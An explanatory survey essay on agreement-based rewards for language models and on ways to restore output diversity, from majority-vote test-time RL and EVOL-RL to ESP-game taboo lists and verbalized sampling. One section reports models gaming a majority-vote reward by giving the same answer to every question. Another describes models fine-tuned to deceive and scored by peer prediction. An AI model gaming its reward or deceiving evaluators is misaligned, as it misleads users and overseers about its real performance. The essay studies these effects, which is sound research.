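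### When the majority is wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model may usually give the right answer but produce an unlucky set of samples, or it may usually give a wrong answer. Taking more samples helps only in the first case. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among nine samples is right 73% of the time and a vote among 65 is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 27% and about 5% of the time.

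A model is likely to be confidently wrong when a tempting shortcut leads to the same mistake each time. In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People who answer quickly tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. If most of a model's samples made this mistake, training would reinforce it. The vote count alone doesn't show whether the answer is right, because samples can agree on a wrong answer as strongly as on a correct one.

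TTRL nevertheless improved accuracy on AIME 2024, although the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, because the model's mistakes were scattered. Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers, two of which are 12 and six of which are all different. The label, 12, is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are correct because those six answers get nothing. In the earlier example with five 12s, if the right answer were 15, seven of the eight rewards would be wrong.

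Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give another reason. Each training step combines many problems, and a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes push it in a shared direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but they calculated that the combined update would make correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems. This transfer also helps explain why TTRL's single answers became more accurate than the starting model's majority votes.

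Reward errors that follow the same rule on every problem do not cancel out. Wilson and colleagues found that reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by always picking the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses changed it. Rewards from a learned reward model also fell measurably short of correct ones.

Raters who prefer typical text would presumably do so on many prompts, so their preference would add up during training instead of averaging out, making outputs blander. This suggests that a slight shared preference could do more damage than frequent unrelated mistakes, although that is an inference from experiments in mathematics.

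### The same answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared majority-vote training with training on correct answers. On two of three sets of problems, the two methods reached about the same peak accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy under majority-vote training peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

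Giving the same answer to every question is an optimal strategy for a majority-vote reward, because that answer always matches the majority. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried about the same strategy in the ESP game, where players could agree by typing "a" for every image. The reward can thus produce both of the faults that people call blandness. It first makes the answers to each question alike, and if training goes on too long, the model can end up giving one generic answer to every question.

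*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models that still reasoned in a largely structured way, then inserted a wrong but consistent final answer. Tuning the training settings can delay a collapse, but accuracy eventually declined under nearly all the settings He and colleagues tried. Even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Larger training sets seem to make collapse worse, as *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also reports. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only 30 problems, a model soon gives the same answer on every attempt at a given problem. Every reward then equals the group's average, so the model has nothing more to learn from. With a steady supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding consistency, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to achieve it.

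Shafayat and colleagues avoided or delayed the collapse in three ways. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, trained only on the easiest third of the problems, or took all the votes from the original model before training began. With fixed votes, the model can no longer earn rewards by changing the majority answer.

Votes can also come from other models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on their own solutions, keeping only those that matched either the model's majority answer or a consensus of different models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the consensus raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.5 points, and the model's own majority raised it by 1.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.5 and 9.0 points respectively, so the consensus didn't consistently work better than the model's own majority.

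### Adding novelty to the vote

EVOL-RL rewards responses that reach the majority answer by different reasoning. A response with the majority answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and one with a minority answer earns between −1 and −0.5. Where it falls in that range depends on how much its reasoning differs from that of the other responses, as measured by embeddings. If four of the five responses with the majority answer, 12, use the same algebra and the fifth uses a diagram, the fifth would probably earn 1 and the most repetitive one 0.5. The ranges don't overlap, so even the most unusual response with a minority answer earns less than any response with the majority answer.

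EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and changes the algorithm so that rare, highly rewarded responses gain probability faster. Zhou and colleagues found that it beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points with one try and 11.8 points with 16 tries across all their training and test sets.

They also measured how often at least one other answer was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. In another test, an AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. The share that used different approaches rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after EVOL-RL, though there were only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

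The novelty reward accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed it from training on MATH-500, accuracy on AIME 2024 with 16 tries fell from 43.2% to 27.0%. In training on AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward lowered that accuracy from 40.9% to 35.6%, while removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 31.4%.

A reward for agreement therefore doesn't have to make all outputs alike, provided that developers can separate what should agree from what should vary. This is easy for a mathematics problem, where the final answers should agree and the methods can vary, but a joke can't be divided this way.

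### Text without a single right answer

Two jokes or stories rarely match word for word, so a program can't measure agreement by counting identical responses. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes looking instead for dense clusters of responses with similar meanings. If developers used closeness to such a cluster as a reward, they would directly reward the most conventional idea.

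Rewarding a model's confidence has a similar effect. The chance that a second sample from a model will match the first is the probability of the first, so rewarding probable text is close to rewarding agreement. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried this for writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They fine-tuned a model on good examples, then rewarded it for the average log-probability of its text under that fine-tuned model. This resembles the typicality term that Zhang and colleagues found in raters' judgments, but here it was the whole reward.

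A model would maximise such a reward by always choosing the most probable next word. The researchers found that training did push the writing towards templates, with less diversity and less meaningful content, an effect they call triviality bias. AI judges still gave the text higher scores on most writing tests. One model, DeepWriter-8B, fell from 70.6 to 69.6 in literature and arts, although most of its other scores rose. Because AI judges usually prefer predictable text, these scores may understate the harm.

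The proposed correction adds a bonus for words that are more probable under the fine-tuned model than under the general model it came from. The bonus shrinks as the fine-tuned model's probability for a word rises, so stock phrases receive little of it. With the correction, DeepWriter-8B's score for literature and arts rose to 74.2.

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward responses to open-ended instructions when a separate model assigns them high probability. A model can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, but the reward still favours unsurprising text, so it could encourage conventional writing in much the same way.

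These methods are more relevant to blandness than votes on mathematics are, but they reward probability rather than votes, and they involve no human raters trying to agree.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use other models' answers without rewarding a match. Their method is a form of peer prediction. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target before and after reading the source. The source earns

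log P(target | source) − log P(target)

Suppose the expert initially gives the target answer a probability of 20%. If a source with sound reasoning raises this to 60%, its reward is log 3, or 1.10. A vague source that would suit any question leaves the probability at 20% and gets a reward of zero. A misleading source that lowers it to 10% gets −0.69.

Plain matching gives the full reward for an answer that everyone expected. Under this formula, by contrast, even a perfect source receives only 0.05 if the expert already gives the target a probability of 95%. If all the models always gave the same answer and the expert knew it, they would all receive zero. The source and target don't have to agree, because a correct solution can help the expert predict where a weaker model will go wrong.

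Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, if the models and the expert start with the same expectations. The theorem assumes each model has one private answer, which it can report or distort, so it doesn't cover the low-effort cues that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown warned about. If two models use the same stock phrases, one model's text might help the expert predict the other's, and the score could reward that shared style.

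To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers. The same training had little effect on models that had not been trained to deceive.

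Using a larger expert did not make the scores more accurate. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The method can also fail when many of the participating models are deceptive. With one expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four participants were deceptive, though with a smaller expert honest answers usually still scored higher.

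Across groups of questions, the correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' initial expectations differ more outside science and mathematics. All of these questions had answers that a program could check. The researchers did not test whether the reward adds variety to jokes or stories, which can be good without helping anyone predict the next response.

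## Taboo lists and other ways to favour the less obvious answer

Developers can reward novelty alongside agreement, as EVOL-RL does, or ban answers that come up too often, as von Ahn and Dabbish did in the ESP game. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected players to agree first on very general words, such as "man" or "picture", and thought that banning these would push later players towards more specific ones.

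### Taboo words in the ESP game

An image entered the game without taboo words. If the first pair matched on "purse", the next pair saw "purse" on a taboo list beside the image and couldn't use that word, its plural or any phrase containing it. The label they agreed on then joined the list, which could show up to six words. Von Ahn and Dabbish considered accepting and banning a word only after several pairs had agreed on it, but they settled on one pair. When players kept skipping an image because they couldn't agree on a new label, the game would retire it for several months.

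A taboo list guarantees that the labels differ, but a new label may still add little information if the earlier ones help to predict it. This is why the average information per label fell from 9.2 bits for the first to 7.5 for the fifth. Robertson and colleagues calculated that labels unrelated to the earlier ones would carry about 9.3 bits each. The four earlier labels therefore made the fifth roughly three and a half times as probable as it would have been if it were unrelated to them.

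These figures don't show that the taboo words influenced the players. Pictures of the sky often contain clouds, so "sky" and "clouds" would tend to appear together as labels even if nobody saw the earlier ones. Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don't Look Here*, tested for this influence by hiding the list from some players. They recruited 40 volunteers, mainly from a technology company and a technical high school, to label up to 15 images. Half saw the taboo words. The others played under the same bans but only learned that a word was taboo if they typed it.

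The researchers measured similarity with WordNet, a database of word meanings. In their example, "dog" has a similarity of 0.76 to "animal" and 0.16 to "glasses". Players who saw the list entered words that were more similar to the taboo words, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the other players. The labels they produced for each image were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.24 compared with 0.17.

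Bodoff and Vaknin suggest that reading a forbidden word brings related words to mind. Their other explanation is that players may use the list to coordinate. If both partners can see that "dog" is taboo, "animal" is an obvious next guess. In that case, the reward for matching would be undermining the taboo list, which von Ahn and Dabbish had added to counteract it.

The effect on individual words was small. The statistical test also treated up to 15 results from the same player as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Because every player faced some bans, the experiment shows only that hidden lists produced more variety than visible ones, and visible lists may still be better than none.

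### Hidden bans

Robertson and colleagues had already proposed hiding the taboo list and telling players only how many words were on it. Partners who matched on a listed word would score nothing, so they would have a reason to start with less obvious words. The researchers also proposed a delay, so that players could match on "frigate bird" at once but on "black" only after ten seconds. They left testing these ideas to future work.

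*KissKissBan* (Ho, Chang and colleagues, 2009) lets a third player, the blocker, choose the banned words. Steinmayr (2011) describes the rules in *Designing Image Labeling Games For More Informative Tags*. Before each round, the blocker has seven seconds to type words that the other two players may not use. The two then have 30 seconds to match, without seeing the list, and lose five seconds each time either enters a blocked word. If they run out of time, they lose points and the blocker gains some, but if they match, the blocker loses.

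An obvious word is now risky because the blocker has probably thought of it too, but a very rare word is still useless because the partner has to type the same word. The best choice is a word the partner will think of and the blocker won't, so the game steers players away from the most common answer while still rewarding agreement.

The blocker also helps prevent cheating. Ipeirotis, Chandrasekar and Bennett point out in *A report on the Human Computation Workshop (HComp 2009)* that if two players keep typing the same unrelated words, the blocker can detect and ban those words. A fixed taboo list for each image would be slower to catch this.

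Ho and colleagues tested KissKissBan on Mechanical Turk, surveyed 17 players, and concluded that the game was fun and collected diverse labels efficiently. According to Steinmayr, they argued that the rules would increase diversity but did not analyse the game mathematically. Steinmayr also thinks that hidden bans can frustrate people, who lose points for breaking a rule they couldn't see. This should matter less in KissKissBan, where a mistake loses a player only a few seconds and benefits someone else.

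### Describing one picture among several

A game doesn't need a list of banned words if the obvious word doesn't help players win. *Karido*, by Steinmayr, Wieser and colleagues, describes a game in which two players see the same nine pictures in different orders. One player describes a particular picture in messages of up to three words, and the other tries to pick it out. If all nine pictures show a red car, "red" and "car" don't help the second player tell them apart.

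The game chooses pictures that share labels. At first there are no labels, so the nine pictures are random and general words are enough to tell them apart. Once players have labelled some pictures "painting" and others "photo", the game starts to group paintings together, and "painting" no longer distinguishes them. The labels should therefore become more specific over time, without anyone deciding which words to ban.

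The researchers ran Karido for six weeks alongside Artigo, a game with the ESP rules that used the same collection of artworks. They counted labels that no player had given to any picture before. Karido produced 2.0 of these per round and Artigo 1.2. New labels become harder to find as labels accumulate, and people played Artigo more, so the researchers also compared the first three weeks alone. The gap in those weeks was smaller, at 2.1 to 1.6.

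Even that comparison gives Karido an advantage, because its rounds covered nine pictures and generally lasted longer than rounds in other games. Every player also had a simulated partner, because two people were rarely waiting at the same time. Few of Karido's labels had been checked thoroughly, so some of the new ones may have been wrong.

*ClueMeIn* (Harris, 2020) combined similar pictures with taboo words. Players described one picture from a set of three to nine similar ones and earned more for unusual clues. After players had given a clue three times for a picture, it became taboo for that picture. The 24 students who played ClueMeIn produced 9.5 labels per picture, compared with 4.4 for the 16 students who played a copy of the ESP game. But the ClueMeIn group played more games (886 compared with 373) and produced slightly fewer labels per game (5.1 compared with 5.6).

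Harris then asked ten other people to identify pictures from their labels. With unordered lists, they were right 89% of the time for ClueMeIn's labels and 68% for the ESP game's. The ClueMeIn lists were about twice as long on average, which must have helped, so the result doesn't show how much more informative each label was.

It may be simpler not to reward matching at all. Goh, Ang and colleagues compared a collaborative labelling game, a competitive one and a plain form for entering labels. Participants preferred the games, but the form seemed to produce better labels. This fits the idea that incentives to match make labels worse, although the games also differed from the form in other ways. Von Ahn and Dabbish needed a game because they wanted people to label pictures without pay, but developers who pay their raters don't need one.

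### Banned names in stories

Language models have their own obvious answers, such as the character names Elara and Elias. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried several ways of making 20 models use them less. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Names repeated slightly more often with it, though the increase could be due to chance.

Giving each model a list of its own 20 most common names worked better. The table shows the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name, averaged across 19 models. It separates names that were already common in the model's stories (at least 2% of characters) from all others. The last column gives the share of characters in the English stories whose first names appear in US birth records.

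| Method | Chance of a shared name | From names already common | From other names | Names in birth records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| List of 20 banned names | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| AI reviewer that rejects overused names | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Several sets of names, with a hidden filter | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

When their usual names were banned, the models began to repeat other names. Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

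They conclude that such lists only move the repetition to other names, but their figures are more favourable than that. The ban reduced the chance of a shared name by more than three quarters, and new repetition offset only about a sixth of the reduction in the old repetition. A ban also creates some new repetition because other names must replace the banned ones. If a model previously gave half its characters names that are now banned, and the relative frequencies of the other names stay the same, each remaining name becomes twice as common, and the chance that two characters share one of those names quadruples.

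The more serious problem is that banning the obvious answer doesn't ensure a good replacement. The names became less natural, and in the German stories the share of names found in a register of newborns fell from 43% to 9%.

Speculative naming, the method in the last row, avoids most of this problem. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names and gives each a probability. A program checks the sets against a list of names the model has used too often, in its earlier stories or in the current run, discards any set that contains one, and chooses the most probable set that remains. Hiding the list from the model may help, since Bodoff and Vaknin's players also gave more varied answers when they couldn't see the taboo words. But the list's constant updating and the choice between five sets could also explain the improvement.

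Most of the gain came from asking for several sets of names. Without a filter, this reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.8%, but some names were still overused. One Qwen model called between 9% and 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories. Each request was independent, so the model had no record of having used the name before.

Speculative naming uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly, while the list of banned names makes the prompt about a third longer. In a blind comparison of 44 pairs of stories, three readers showed no significant preference for or against the stories with filtered names. More varied names did not bring more varied plots, since the stories remained nearly as similar to one another in meaning as before.

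Developers can also build a ban into the model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe two methods from *Antislop*, a 2025 paper by Paech and colleagues. One blocks overused phrases while the model is writing and makes it choose again. The other trains the model to avoid them, which is about 90% effective and reduces quality by less than 1%. In a version of Gemma trained this way, the banned names became rare but others grew more common. The training also halved the repetition of opening phrases in English sentences, but the most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before.

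### Writing responses and judging them

A taboo list works when someone has to come up with an answer, but a rater only chooses between finished responses. If the rules forbid voting for the more typical response, the other one wins automatically, so the vote gives no information about which is better.

Developers could instead apply the list earlier, to the people or models that write the responses. Raters would then see fewer stock answers, but their preferences would not change. Suppose a ban makes both responses in a pair much less typical, but one is still a standard deviation more typical than the other. If the HelpSteer estimate holds for such pairs, raters will still find the more typical one more helpful about 59% of the time. The reward model will still learn that typical text is better, and may give an even higher score to the stock answers the ban excluded from the data.

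Taboo lists are therefore better suited to collecting examples for supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates what it is given. Much of the loss of variety in Olmo 3 and other models had already happened by the end of this stage, so more varied examples could make a real difference. A contractor writing a story could see a list of names and plots that earlier contractors had used or, better, be alerted only after using one of them. The lists would have to be limited to open-ended prompts, because contractors answering a factual question, such as the boiling point of water, need to be free to repeat the correct answer.

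### Training on rare but good responses

Developers can counteract a preference for typical responses by changing which comparisons they train on. Diverse Preference Optimization, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects pairs of responses by rarity as well as quality. Suppose, for example, that a model writes eight jokes about coffee. Five are the same pun about getting mugged, two are incoherent and one is a good joke about an espresso machine. Ordinary preference data might pair any two of them. A method that favours rarity would discard the incoherent jokes, then train the model to prefer the espresso joke to the pun.

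The formula from *Verbalized Sampling* shows what such a method could achieve. In that formula, raters' preference for typical text adds α log π_ref to the reward. Suppose the selection of rare winners subtracts δ log π_ref, where δ is the strength of the correction. This simplifies what happens when developers select pairs, but it leads to a clear result. The exponent on the reference model's probabilities becomes

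γ = 1 + (α − δ)/β

If δ equals α, the correction cancels the raters' bias and γ is 1, so equally good responses keep their original proportions. A larger δ makes rare responses more common than they were in the reference model. For example, if the three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the reference model, and β is 0.1, α is 0.05 and δ is 0.10, then γ is 0.5 and the probabilities become about 42%, 32% and 26%.

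The result is exactly the same if α is zero and δ is 0.05, so training on rare winners can increase variety even if the raters don't prefer typical text. Its success is therefore not evidence that they do, and it can't show whether any such preference comes from pressure to agree.

The main practical difficulty is telling good rare responses from those that are rare because they are bad. If the quality check is weak, the training will reward mistakes. The measure of rarity can also be misleading. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a finding by Deshpande and colleagues that common measures of diversity are biased towards short texts, so a developer who relied on them might train a model to write less. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new version of a model, and users who can't change the model's weights can't do this training at all.

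Some newer methods aim to let users control variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with mode tokens, explicit markers meant to lead to different kinds of answers. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to vary its samples on demand. It reports that reinforcement learning preserved diversity in mathematics and coding when it started from such a model, whereas sampling collapsed when it started from a standard fine-tuned model. A program can check the answers in both tasks, so that collapse doesn't depend on what human raters like.

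### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. They can then pick one or have a program draw one at random.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the method works because it changes the most likely reply. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke every time. If the prompt asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most likely reply is a varied set, which they argue resembles the range of jokes the model learned before preference training. Users can also ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds generally produced more variety.

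The researchers tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses to each prompt. The table shows the average embedding distance between responses, as a percentage.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One response, then repeatedly "another" | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
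| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking a model for five responses with their probabilities made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response. Asking for five without probabilities produced most of that gain, and nearly nine tenths of it for jokes. One likely reason is that the model has its earlier jokes in context when it writes the next one, so they work much like a growing taboo list. The same is true when a user keeps asking for another joke in a conversation.

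People saw more benefit from the probabilities in longer texts. Thirty participants rated how different pairs of stories were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, the averages were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so a plain list was almost as good.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over simply asking for all the answers. It used a set of simple questions and measured coverage, which is how much of the range of possible answers a model gave in up to 100 tries. GPT-4o reached 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities, while Llama 8B reached 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. The prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* did worse than the plain request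 with both models, reaching 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with Llama 8B. The questions had many short answers, so asking for a list may have been enough.

Asking for more at once can reduce quality. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered an AI judge's scores by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 for two larger ones. Having the models reason first nearly eliminated the loss in the smaller models and raised the larger models' scores by 1.6 points. The judge may have marked some responses down just because they were unusual. Quality also falls if the user asks for too many responses at once, so the researchers stopped at five.

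The amount of computing required depends on what the user needs. At five answers per request, 30 jokes take six requests instead of 30. But the model has to write five stories for a user who wants only one, unless it varies only a small part of the text, as speculative naming does.

More varied examples can also improve training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems in several ways, then fine-tuned other models on the problems and solutions. Before this training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 40.7% on three mathematics tests. It scored 34.5% after training on problems that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time, 42.1% with problems from plain lists, and 45.5% with problems from verbalized sampling. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the trained model's own answers became more varied.

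Verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity by Zhang and colleagues' measure, which shows that preference training need not erase a model's less obvious answers. This result is much weaker evidence about why the model stopped giving those answers. Zhang and colleagues devised the method because they believed that raters' preference for typical text had narrowed the models, but the prompt should work on any model that can still produce varied answers and tends to give only the most likely ones. They also found that it increased diversity at every later stage of training they tested, including after supervised fine-tuning alone, before the model had learned from any comparisons between responses.
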